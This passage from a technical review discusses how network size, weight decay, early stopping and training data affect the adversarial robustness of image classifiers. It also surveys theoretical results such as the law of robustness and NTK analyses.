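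Their remedy is to start with ε = 0 and raise it gradually to its target. On MNIST with ε = 0.4, this raised a LeNet's accuracy under Square Attack from 80.4% to 83.2%. On CIFAR-10, a linear increase improved a VGG network's clean accuracy from 71.8% to 76.4% but hardly changed its robust accuracy, while ResNet-18 gained about 1.5 points under the improved PGD attack from AutoAttack. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) found no benefit for ResNet-18, which scored 48.5% under AutoAttack with a constant ε and between 48.2% and 48.5% with a gradual start. The method probably matters most for networks that would otherwise learn nothing, and Liu and colleagues consider it necessary for small models.

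They also point to earlier work that obtained small robust networks by pruning large ones, which means deleting many of their weights. If a pruned network is robust, then a robust setting of its weights exists, and the difficulty in training a small network directly is finding that setting. Large networks may therefore be needed partly because they make the search easier. The pruned classifier takes less computation to run, but someone still has to train a large network first.

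### Width, design and growth

Researchers also disagree about which kind of size helps. *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (2020) questions the benefit of width in its title. Huang et al. later found that adding parameters does not always make an adversarially trained network more robust, and that narrowing the network's last stage sometimes improves robustness.

Pang and colleagues' results show how much robustness depends on a network's design. With the same training, ResNet-18 scored 48.5% under AutoAttack, and a WideResNet with 34 layers and ten times the basic width scored 52.2%. DenseNet-121, in which each layer receives the outputs of many earlier ones, scored 51.6%, though Pang and colleagues chose it for a comparison of networks with about as many parameters as ResNet-18.

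Another way to get a compact network is to grow one during training. Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *GRAPE*, started with a ResNet-18 whose blocks had a quarter of their usual internal width, and widened one block by about 15% at regular intervals. For each block, they estimated the number of independent directions in which its output varied on attacked images, and divided this by the block's current internal width. They widened the block with the highest ratio because it was using its capacity most heavily. The new units' outgoing connections started at zero, so adding the units did not disturb what the network had learned.

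GRAPE also uses a stabiliser from earlier work, which trains the network to keep a low loss when its weights change slightly in a harmful direction. All the networks below need the same amount of computation, to within 1%, to classify an image. The attack is PGD with 20 steps at ε = 8.

| CIFAR-10 network | Parameters, relative to ResNet-18 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
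| Fixed ResNet-18 | 100% | 82.74% | 51.70% |
| Grown, without stabiliser | 75% | 82.82% | 53.28% |
| Fixed ResNet-18, with stabiliser | 100% | 81.71% | 56.05% |
| Grown back to a full ResNet-18 in a set order, with stabiliser | 100% | 82.51% | 56.52% |
| GRAPE | 79% | 82.43% | 56.94% |

Most of GRAPE's 5.2-point gain comes from the stabiliser, which raised accuracy under attack by 4.4 points without any growth. When both use the stabiliser, the network grown back to a full ResNet-18 and the fixed one differ by half a point, and the paper gives no measure of variation between runs. This is weak support for Ye and colleagues' argument, based on the grown network beating the fixed one, that the order in which a network acquires its weights matters.

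The second row is better evidence for compactness. Without the stabiliser, the grown network had a quarter fewer parameters than the fixed one and was 1.6 points more accurate under attack. Ye and colleagues did not run AutoAttack, so they may have overestimated all these accuracies. GRAPE's network is compact only by recent standards, with nearly 50 times as many parameters as CNN-L2.

### Robust overfitting

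Galloway and colleagues suspected that large networks overfit, and there is good evidence that they do in adversarial training. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, showed that if adversarial training continues for too long, a network keeps improving on attacked training images while its robust accuracy on test images falls. They found this effect, called robust overfitting, on SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with both L∞ and L2 attacks. By contrast, large networks trained on clean images usually suffer little from long training.

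The simplest remedy for overfitting is early stopping: keeping the version of the network that did best on attacked images held out from training. Rice and colleagues found that none of the other remedies they tried, including regularisation and altering the training images, did much better than early stopping on its own. They also found that test performance could get worse and then better as networks grew, a pattern called double descent, but that this did not explain the overfitting.

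Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* that some large networks have almost no error on attacked training data and still do well on new attacked data, if the classes are well separated and the perturbations are suitably limited. The proof constructs these networks but doesn't show that training would find them.

### What a little more weight decay does

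Pang and colleagues noticed that papers on adversarial training used different weight-decay coefficients, mostly 0.0001, 0.0002 or 0.0005, and often compared methods without accounting for the difference. They therefore varied only the coefficient, on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8. The networks in the lower half of the table are twice as wide as those in the upper half, so they have about four times as many parameters. The PGD attack took ten steps from each of five starting points.

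| WideResNet with 34 layers | Weight decay | Clean accuracy | PGD | AutoAttack | Retained share (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times basic width | 0.0001 | 85.9% | 49.5% | 46.4% | 54% |
| 10 times basic width | 0.0002 | 86.1% | 52.1% | 48.7% | 57% |
| 10 times basic width | 0.0005 | 86.1% | 56.6% | 52.2% | 61% |
| 20 times basic width | 0.0001 | 86.2% | 49.7% | 47.6% | 55% |
| 20 times basic width | 0.0002 | 86.7% | 51.4% | 49.0% | 57% |
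| 20 times basic width | 0.0005 | 87.0% | 57.6% | 53.3% | 61% |

For the narrower network, raising the weight decay coefficient from 0.0001 to 0.0005 added 7 points of accuracy under PGD and nearly 6 under AutoAttack. Clean accuracy changed by only 0.2 points, so the network became harder to fool rather than just better at classifying. Doubling the width at a fixed coefficient added about one point or less under AutoAttack. These results are the strongest evidence so far that weight decay helps a modern network at the usual perturbation size.

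Early stopping alone doesn't explain the gain. Pang and colleagues kept the best version of every network, and the ranking stayed the same when they also lowered the learning rate earlier, before overfitting began. Plots of the decision boundary around an image showed a wider margin with the larger weight decay coefficient, as the tilting account would predict. But these networks use batch normalisation, so weight decay may also have helped by raising the effective learning rate, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

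The gain depends on the training method. With TRADES, a form of adversarial training that explicitly balances clean and robust accuracy, raising the weight decay coefficient from 0.0002 to 0.0005 added 2 to 4 points of accuracy under AutoAttack. With two faster methods, it added 1 to 1.5 points. Label smoothing, which Galloway and colleagues also used for CNN-L2, added less than a point in most tests.

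These results suggest that the large network in the 2018 comparison, Madry's, was poorly tuned. According to Pang and colleagues, it was trained with a weight decay coefficient of 0.0002 and no early stopping. Their own WideResNet, with a coefficient of 0.0005, kept 66% of its clean accuracy under PGD, compared with 52% for the Madry network and 72% for the small February network. Its robust accuracy was 56.6%, about 16 points above the small network's. The attacks differed in their numbers of steps and starting points, but not enough to explain a gap that large. The advice to use more weight decay was good for large networks as well as small ones.

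### Adjusting the weight decay during training

Using a single weight decay coefficient, λ, throughout training forces a difficult compromise between overfitting and underfitting. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Ardekani (2022), in *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay*, trained a 28-layer WideResNet on CIFAR-10 with many different values of λ. With small values, robust accuracy on held-out images rose and then fell as the network overfit. Large values prevented the fall but also stopped the network from fitting the training images. Some overfitting remained even at the best value, 0.00089.

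Their method recalculates λ at every step. Let w be the weights, g the gradient of the loss on the current batch of attacked images, and r a constant that the researcher chooses. Then

λ = r‖g‖ / ‖w‖

Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero with a strength of λ‖w‖, which now equals r‖g‖. With r = 0.022, this pull is always about 2.2% as strong as the pull of the training images. If ‖w‖ is 40 and ‖g‖ is 2, λ is 0.0011. If the weights then shrink to a length of 10 and the gradient stays the same, λ rises to 0.0044. With a fixed λ, the pull would have fallen to a quarter of its strength. Training uses 90% of the new λ and 10% of the previous average to smooth out differences between batches. These calculations add almost no computation to training.

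Ghiasi and colleagues reason that mislabelled images produce large gradients late in training, after the network has fitted the correctly labelled ones. The adaptive rule then strengthens weight decay just when the network is about to fit the errors. They tested this using standard training on CIFAR-100 with 20% of the labels changed at random. When trained on these corrupted labels, a network with adaptive decay scored about 4 points higher than a network that had done equally well when both were trained on correct labels. Fitting wrong labels also tilted the boundary in Tanay and Griffin's linear experiments.

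For adversarial training, both kinds of decay were tuned separately on six datasets, and early stopping was used throughout. Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, and Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothes.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy, fixed λ | Clean accuracy, adaptive λ | AutoAttack, fixed λ | AutoAttack, adaptive λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.3% | 87.1% | 45.2% | 50.0% |
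| CIFAR-100 | 60.2% | 61.4% | 22.5% | 27.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 47.9% | 48.5% | 16.7% | 19.7% |
| SVHN | 92.0% | 93.0% | 44.2% | 47.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 84.0% | 85.4% | 78.7% | 79.2% |
| Flowers | 91.0% | 90.4% | 32.4% | 39.2% |

Robust accuracy rose on all six datasets and clean accuracy on five, so the two conflicted little at these settings. But the baselines may have been weak. The fixed-λ network scored 45.2% on CIFAR-10, while Pang and colleagues reached 52.2% with a somewhat deeper WideResNet and an ordinary fixed coefficient.

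Ghiasi and colleagues also repeated the CIFAR-100 test with ASAM, an optimiser that looks for weights where small changes barely increase the loss, and the results show how much tuning matters. A fixed λ of 0.0005 gave 22.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, and a new search for the best fixed value raised this to 26.4%. Adaptive decay gave 29.5%, about three points more than the retuned fixed λ, which is a smaller advantage than the one in the table.

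The adaptive networks had much smaller weights, with a total length of 13 instead of 51 on CIFAR-100. With batch normalisation, we can infer little from this alone about the function the network computes. However, on four of the six datasets, the adaptive networks also scored better on the fixed-λ objective than the networks trained to minimise it. Ordinary training had therefore missed a better solution, much as Liu and colleagues argued that it misses robust settings of small networks.

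### From 46% to 75%

The Madry network classified 45.8% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly under PGD at ε = 8, and about 44% under AutoAttack. Better training methods alone now allow a much smaller network to exceed that. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports 50.5% under AutoAttack, averaged over four runs, for a ResNet-18 with about a quarter of the Madry network's parameters. The method is a form of fast adversarial training, which saves time by using attacks that need less computation but can suddenly lose all its robustness. A safeguard prevented this collapse, which otherwise occurred in half the runs.

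The highest scores still come from very large networks trained with a lot of extra data. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed the 98 robust CIFAR-10 models on the RobustBench leaderboard for L∞ attacks at ε = 8. The best model had 75.28% robust accuracy and 93.6% clean accuracy. The newest model on the leaderboard was from 2024, so a later model that nobody had submitted could score higher.

That model is a WideResNet with 94 layers and 16 times the basic width, modified after training with a method called MeanSparse (*MeanSparse*, 2024). The method computes the average of each internal channel over the training set and removes small variations around it, so an attacker can no longer exploit them. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) had already reached 73.71% with the same design in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*.

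| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madry network | about 46 million | 87.3% | about 44% |
| WideResNet-70-16, the best WideResNet before 2024 | 267 million | not given | 70.7% |
| WideResNet-82-8 | 79 million | 93.1% | 71.6% |
| WideResNet-94-16 | over 316 million | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| WideResNet-94-16 with MeanSparse | over 316 million | 93.6% | 75.3% |

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so Bartoldson and colleagues used an image generator to make 300 million more. Their largest network processed 500 million images in training, each attacked with ten steps of PGD, and the training took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. They used label smoothing and a weight decay coefficient of 0.0005, the value that Pang and colleagues recommended. Even this network is nearly six percentage points less accurate on clean images than the best model with standard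 training, which reaches 99.5%.

To find out how size and data contribute, Bartoldson and colleagues trained WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images. They then fitted a formula for the loss:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and E is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited. The other constants come from the fit, and B and E also depend on how realistic the generated images are. With realistic images, the best use of extra computation is to increase N and D at about the same rate. For a hundred times more computation, the network should be about nine times larger and the dataset about eleven times larger.

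By this measure, earlier record networks were too large for the amount of data they saw. The 79-million-parameter network in the table beat one more than three times its size when both were trained with the same amount of computation. The extra capacity wasted computation in this case, because the larger network had to be trained on fewer images to stay within the same limit. The formula gives no reason to think extra parameters do harm when data is plentiful. The smallest network in the study also had over 30 times as many parameters as CNN-L2, so the study provides little evidence about networks that small.

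Further gains from size and data alone seem to require far more computation. Bartoldson and colleagues' formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off at about 90%, even with unlimited perfect data. Getting close to that would take around 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024. This estimate extrapolates across nine orders of magnitude, so the exact figure is unreliable. It also assumes 2024 training methods, and better methods have already raised the accuracy of networks as small as ResNet-18.

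The 90% ceiling may be due to the test images as much as to the networks. Bartoldson and colleagues had three members of their team try to classify the 2,629 attacked images that their best network got wrong. Assuming people would get all the other attacked images right, average human accuracy on the full set would also be about 90%. The team judged 727 of the images invalid because the attack had erased the object or made it look convincingly like something else. Without those images, the network's accuracy rises to 79.5% and estimated human accuracy to 96.5%, a gap of 17 percentage points.

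## Does theory predict a trade-off between capacity and robustness?

Arguments about small networks often merge three different claims:

- A network needs a lot of capacity to fit its training data robustly.
- Capacity that a network doesn't need makes it easier to fool.
- Accuracy conflicts with robustness, whatever the size of the network.

Mądry and colleagues argued that robust fitting requires capacity, while Galloway and colleagues argued that surplus capacity is harmful. Both could be right, since a network might need a million parameters and still be harmed by having a billion. Theory supports the need for capacity well, at least for networks that fit noisy training data, but it gives very little support to the idea that surplus capacity is harmful in itself.

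### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that fitting noisy data smoothly takes many more parameters than just fitting it. They measured smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, which limits how steep the function can be. Suppose a network f has p parameters and fits n training examples with d input values each. Then, with high probability,

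Lip(f) ≥ (δ/σ) · √(nd/p)

up to constants and logarithmic factors. Here σ² is the noise level, the average squared error that would remain even for someone who knew the correct average label for every input. The training error is δ below that level, which is possible only if the network has fitted some of the noise.

The theorem has three assumptions:

- The labels contain some noise. Without it, a small network might fit the data both perfectly and smoothly.
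- A small change in the parameters changes the output by a limited amount, and the parameters are not astronomically large.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, or are a mixture of groups that do. This means that the values of any smooth function cluster tightly around their average, and more tightly in higher dimensions.

Isoperimetry holds for normally distributed data and for points spread evenly over a sphere. It is not known whether photographs satisfy it.

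The proof begins with a single function with Lipschitz constant L and labels of +1 or −1 chosen by coin tosses. To fit the labels, the function must be near +1 on about half of the images and near −1 on the rest. Its values on at least one of these halves must be far from its average, which isoperimetry makes very unlikely. Ignoring constants, the chance is about e^(−d/L²) for one image and e^(−nd/L²) for the whole dataset.

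A network with p parameters can represent about e^p functions if we count nearly identical ones as one. The chance that any of them fits the labels is therefore at most about e^(p − nd/L²). For a network with 184,800 parameters, data the size of CIFAR-10 and L = 10, the exponent is 184,800 − 1,536,000, so a fit is practically impossible. A fit becomes plausible only when L reaches about √(nd/p).

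The limit is close to the best possible. Bubeck and Sellke construct a smooth function that fits the data by placing a bump at each training point, with a height that matches the point's label. The bumps don't overlap because random points on a high-dimensional sphere are far enough apart. Storing the points and their labels takes n(d + 1) numbers, about the nd parameters that the law requires for a Lipschitz constant near 1.

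### What the law gives for CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each, so nd is about 154 million. The table shows √(nd/p) for the networks in the 2018 comparisons, first with d = 3,072 and then with d = 40.

| Network | Parameters | Limit with d = 3,072 | Limit with d = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-L2 | 184,800 | 29 | 3.3 |
| February network | about 750,000 | 14 | 1.6 |
| Madry network | about 46 million | 1.8 | 0.2 |

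Images are scaled to a typical length of 1, and the labels are +1 and −1. Any function that outputs both labels must have a Lipschitz constant of at least about 1, so a lower bound below 1 rules out none of these functions.

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are similar, so images vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent ways. Bubeck and Sellke hope that the law holds for this smaller, effective dimension. They cite estimates of slightly more than 10 for MNIST and about 40 for ImageNet. The last column uses 40 for CIFAR-10 only as an illustration.

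The figures also omit large constants. One version of the proof divides nd by 10,000, which makes every limit a hundred times lower and leaves even CNN-L2 unconstrained. The figures also leave out the factor δ/σ, which equals 1 when a network perfectly fits entirely random labels. If instead 1% of the labels in a two-class problem were flipped, the factor would be about 0.2 for a perfect fit, and the limit of 29 would fall to about 6. The ratio between networks is more informative than the limits, and the limit for CNN-L2 is 16 times that for the Madry network.

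Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with the MNIST experiments of Mądry and colleagues, in a discussion they call highly speculative. In those experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached roughly 95% at 3 million. With an effective dimension between 15 and 150, the law requires 1 to 10 million parameters. This is closer to the experimental results than the old rule of one parameter per training example, which they put at around 10,000 here. But the jump may have another cause, since Liu and colleagues' work suggests that training can fail to find robust weights in small networks even when they exist.

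For ImageNet, the same reasoning gives an estimate of 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the robust networks of 2021 had 0.1 to 1 billion. Bubeck and Sellke suggested that good robust ImageNet models might not exist yet simply because networks were too small.

### Networks that leave the noise alone

The law applies only to networks that fit the noise, so it does not refute the 2018 claim. It also implies that a network with few parameters and a low Lipschitz constant can't fit the noise, and strong weight decay is one way to get such a network. Galloway and colleagues limited the width of CNN-L2 to keep it from memorising training pictures. Bubeck and Sellke pointed out that stopping training when the training error reaches the noise level would avoid the need for a large network. They took the success of early stopping in Rice and colleagues' experiments as confirmation.

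This lowered the small networks' clean accuracy. A network can leave noise unfitted without losing accuracy on new images, because nobody can predict noise. But CIFAR-10 has very little noise, since the best model with standard training classifies 99.5% of the test images correctly. Galloway and colleagues' February network classified only 55.6% correctly, so most of its errors came from real patterns that it had failed to learn. The law does not limit the robustness of a network that underfits this badly.

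Record-breaking large networks may avoid the law in another way. The largest network of Bartoldson and colleagues has over 316 million parameters, about twice nd for the original CIFAR-10 training set, but they trained it on 300 million generated images. For those images, nd is about 900 billion and √(nd/p) is about 54. With so much data, the network has little opportunity to memorise individual images, so it probably doesn't fit the noise either.

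If a network does fit the noise, weight decay hardly changes the limit, because the size of the weights enters only through a logarithm. Compression doesn't help much either. If most of the weights are zero, the limit depends mainly on the number of nonzero weights. Training a small network to imitate a large one gains at most a factor logarithmic in the size of the large network.

### From training error to new images

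The law relates smoothness to error on training images, but users care about error on new images under attack. Bubeck and Sellke called the connection between the two a "fantastic open problem". *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of it.

They start with a simple inequality. If a function has squared training error R and Lipschitz constant L, an L2 attack of size r can raise its training error to at most (√R + Lr)². Its error on new attacked data is at least σ², since it can't predict the noise there. The gap between the two is therefore at least

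σ² − (√R + Lr)²

For example, suppose σ² = 0.04, L = 2 and r = 0.05, and the function fits its training data perfectly. Its training error under attack is at most 0.01, but its error on new attacked data is at least 0.04. A smooth function that fits noise therefore does better under attack on its training data than on new data.

More and colleagues then asked whether limits on the Lipschitz constant change when the error includes an attack. They used a limit of order n^(1/d), which applies to data of any distribution and goes back to *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022). The limit's order stayed the same when they considered all functions with a given Lipschitz constant, but the limit depended on the size of the attack when they considered only functions with small error.

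This is of little use for image classifiers, because the law is much weaker in high dimensions without isoperimetry. For CIFAR-10, n^(1/d) is 50,000^(1/3,072), or about 1.004. Results for particular kinds of data may be more useful. For instance, *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) covers a broad family of distributions that includes the normal distribution.

### Distances instead of slopes

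A Lipschitz constant is a function's steepest slope anywhere, so it can be a poor guide to how the function behaves near a typical image. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit noisy data and still be almost flat on average. Another drawback is that a classifier's Lipschitz constant changes with the scale of its scores.

*The Price of Robustness* avoids both problems by using class stability, the average L2 distance from an image to the nearest point that the classifier assigns to another class. It proves a version of the law for this distance. Suppose that a classifier belongs to a finite set F, and that its training error is clearly lower than the lowest true error any member of F can achieve. Then, with high probability, its class stability is at most of order

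√(log|F| / (nd)) or 1/√d

whichever is larger. The logarithm of |F| plays the role of the number of parameters. With about as many parameters as training examples, the average distance to the boundary is at most of order 1/√d, which is 0.018 for CIFAR-10 in the same units as before. An average distance near 1 takes about nd parameters.

For networks whose weights can be any real number, the paper proves the law only for a stricter measure, the average gap between scores divided by the Lipschitz constant. This restriction matters little in practice because a computer that stores each weight in 32 bits can represent only finitely many networks, and log|F| is then about 22p.

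The definition of noise is also broader here and includes anything that no classifier in F can learn, even if every label is correct. The theorem can therefore apply to clean data when the networks are poorly suited to it.

The experiments used fully connected networks with four or eight hidden layers, at widths from 128 to 2,048, and convolutional networks of various widths on CIFAR-10. Every network had to reach 99% training accuracy. The researchers excluded the eight-layer network with a width of 128 on CIFAR-10 because it had not reached that level after 400 passes. To estimate distances, they ran several L2 attacks of increasing size on the test images.

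On CIFAR-10, class stability rose with width and then levelled off, as did test accuracy. The size of the weights did not follow this trend. The widest fully connected network had about 36 million parameters, less than a quarter of nd, so stability levelled off well before the network reached the theoretical requirement. The paper attributes the levelling off to accuracy, because a decision boundary that is already close to the best possible one can't move further from the images without causing more mistakes.

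On MNIST, the wider eight-layer networks were at first less stable than the narrow ones, because the narrow ones had trained for longer. When every network trained for seven passes over the data, stability increased with width, as expected.

These results support the claim that fitting training data robustly requires capacity, but they are weak evidence about useful classifiers. The fully connected networks classified only about half of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and class stability includes the distances for misclassified images too. All the networks had nearly memorised their training data, so the experiments don't cover small networks that strong weight decay prevents from memorising it.

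In one small experiment on artificial, normally distributed data, the widest networks became less stable when the data had a large variance, which weakens isoperimetry. When the variance was small, stability rose with width. The paper calls for more tests before drawing conclusions.

### Does unused capacity do harm?

The minimum Lipschitz constant in the law falls as p grows, so the law gives no reason to expect extra parameters to do harm. It doesn't guarantee a benefit either, because a network with enough parameters for a smooth fit may still learn a steep one. According to *The Price of Robustness*, Bombari and co-authors proved that enough parameters do lead to a smooth fit in one simplified kind of network but not in another.

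*A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves that, for networks with one hidden layer, the limit depends on the number of distinct bends in the function, so unused units don't affect it. Each ReLU unit bends the function along a flat surface. If the function has k distinct bends, its Lipschitz constant must be at least of order √(n/k), apart from a logarithmic factor. A network with 1,000 hidden units but only 100 distinct bends therefore has the same limit as one with 100 units.

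This version also allows weights of any size, although Bubeck and Sellke had shown that three-layer networks with unlimited weights can violate the law of robustness. Shmalo's argument is that at almost every point where one unit bends, no other unit does, so the change in slope there comes from that unit alone. If the function has Lipschitz constant L, this change can't exceed 2L. A function with a small L can therefore be rewritten with moderate weights, however large the original ones were. With more layers, bends can interact, and the argument no longer applies.

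Very wide networks provide a more direct test of whether surplus capacity harms robustness. In *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, Hou, Peng and Yang (2026) studied regression with networks so wide that their weights barely move during training. In this limit, called the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime, it is possible to calculate what the network learns. The attacker could move each input by a distance of up to r.

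Hou and colleagues proved that such a network is as robust as possible if training stops at the right time. For a sufficiently smooth true function, its squared error under attack is of order

n^(−2s/(2s+d)) + r²

where s measures how smooth the true function is. No other method can achieve a better order. The first term comes from having limited data, and the second from the attack, which changes the true value even if the model is perfect.

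If training instead continues until the network fits every example, the error under attack is at least a constant times log(nrᵈ), where nrᵈ is roughly the number of training points within the attacker's reach. This lower bound grows without limit as data accumulates, provided that the attacker can reach more and more points. The attacker can move an input to whichever nearby training point has the largest label error, and the fitted function reproduces that error. Among N normally distributed errors, the largest is about √(2 log N) times their standard deviation, and squaring it gives the logarithm in the bound.

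Low error on ordinary data doesn't guarantee low error under attack. Hou and colleagues examined a model designed to fit every noisy point with a very narrow spike. Its ordinary error approaches zero as data accumulates, but its error under attack grows without limit. They also trained a network with 100,000 hidden units on ten noisy points. The error under attack fell and then rose, and the final function had sharp peaks at the training points.

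The network in this theory is infinitely wide, so it has as much surplus capacity as possible, yet it reaches the best possible robustness. It becomes less robust when it fits the noise. Early stopping has much the same effect here as penalising weights for moving away from their starting values, and longer training corresponds to a weaker penalty. The theory therefore supports Galloway and colleagues' case for regularisation but not their case against large networks.

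The result is compatible with Bubeck and Sellke's finding that a large enough network can fit noise smoothly, because the two results assume different distances between training points. If two inputs are 0.01 apart and noise gives them labels of +1 and −1, any function that fits both has a slope of at least 200 between them, however many parameters it has. In Bubeck and Sellke's setting, random points in high dimensions are far apart, so fitting noise doesn't require such steep slopes. Hou and colleagues fix the dimension and let the points become crowded. CIFAR-10 is more like Bubeck and Sellke's setting, since an attacker who can change each pixel value by at most 8 levels can rarely turn one training image into another. The growth with log(nrᵈ) therefore probably doesn't apply to CIFAR-10.

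### Narrow networks that memorise robustly

Capacity also depends on a network's shape. Egosi, Yehudai and Shamir (2025), in *Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization*, asked how wide a ReLU network must be to give the right label everywhere within a distance r of each of N training points. They assumed that points from different classes are at least δ apart, so r must be less than δ/2 for L2 attacks. They proved that a network of width k, where k is no more than slightly above the input dimension, can do this if r/δ is at most

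a · N^(−2/(k−6))

where a depends on the input dimension and the type of attack. For 50,000 points, the power of N is 0.004 at a width of 10 and 0.61 at a width of 50. A width that grows only with the logarithm of N is therefore enough to keep the protected distance from shrinking as the dataset grows.

Egosi and colleagues also proved that, for some datasets, no network of width k can fit the data robustly, however deep it is, if r/δ is above a constant times N^(−2/k). For a fixed r/δ, width must therefore grow at least logarithmically with N. But the constant is so large that, for L2 attacks and 50,000 points, the proof rules out only widths of one and two.

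These networks are narrow but large, because their depth grows with the number of training points. Ignoring constants, a network of width 50 for 50,000 points would have about 14 million layers and 35 billion weights, more than 200 times nd for CIFAR-10. The theorem is consistent with the law of robustness and doesn't show that a network like CNN-L2 could memorise CIFAR-10 robustly. It shows only that suitable weights exist, and there is no reason to expect ordinary training to find them in a network that deep.

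### Simple classifiers that must choose

The theorems so far concern noisy data. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that robustness can require a more complex classifier even when nothing needs to be memorised. In one example, each input is a long list of +1s and −1s, and each entry independently matches the label with probability 0.51. An L∞ attacker can change each entry by up to 0.5.

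With 40,000 numbers, a linear classifier that adds them up is right more than 99.99% of the time, because the sum is about 800 in the right direction, with a standard deviation of about 200. But the attacker can shift the sum by 20,000. A classifier that first rounds each number to +1 or −1 undoes the attack completely and stays just as accurate. Rounding is not linear, and Nakkiran proved that no linear classifier can come close to this robustness.

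A linear classifier can avoid losing accuracy under attack only if its clean accuracy is close to chance. If it uses just one of the input numbers, its clean and robust accuracy are both 51%, because the attacker can't change that number's sign. Its retained share is therefore 100%, although it is barely better than guessing. Using more numbers improves clean accuracy but gives the attacker more to change.

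Weight decay doesn't help here. The difference between the class means has the same value in every position, so strong decay leads to the classifier that adds up all the numbers with equal weights. Its tilting angle is zero, but the attack still defeats it because the classifier can't round the numbers, which would take extra capacity.

Nakkiran's other example makes the difference in complexity between ordinary and robust classifiers as large as possible. One number in the input reveals the label but is small enough for an attacker to erase. The remaining numbers also determine the label, but only through a function that takes exponentially long to compute. An ordinary classifier can just read the one number, whereas a robust one has to compute the function. Real image classes are unlikely to be this extreme, but a network could rely on a faint texture when recognising the shape would take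 more capacity.

Some recent evidence of this kind comes from real images. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) reports that models that learned more complex functions were usually more robust to FGSM, PGD and two similar attacks. However, a preference for simpler functions could help against Pixle, an attack that uses only the model's scores. Gradient masking could explain part of the greater robustness to the other four attacks.

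Tsipras and co-authors had described a task where accuracy and robustness must conflict, because an accurate classifier exists but a good robust one does not. In Nakkiran's examples, the conflict disappears once the classifier is complex enough. Nakkiran thought this more plausible for images, because people seem to recognise them robustly.

Progress on CIFAR-10 partly fits his view. The largest network of Bartoldson and colleagues, with more capacity, more data and better training, has higher clean and robust accuracy than the Madry network, so the older network was not at a fundamental limit. But the newer network is still less accurate on clean images than the best standard-trained model, and no theorem determines how much of that gap larger networks could close.
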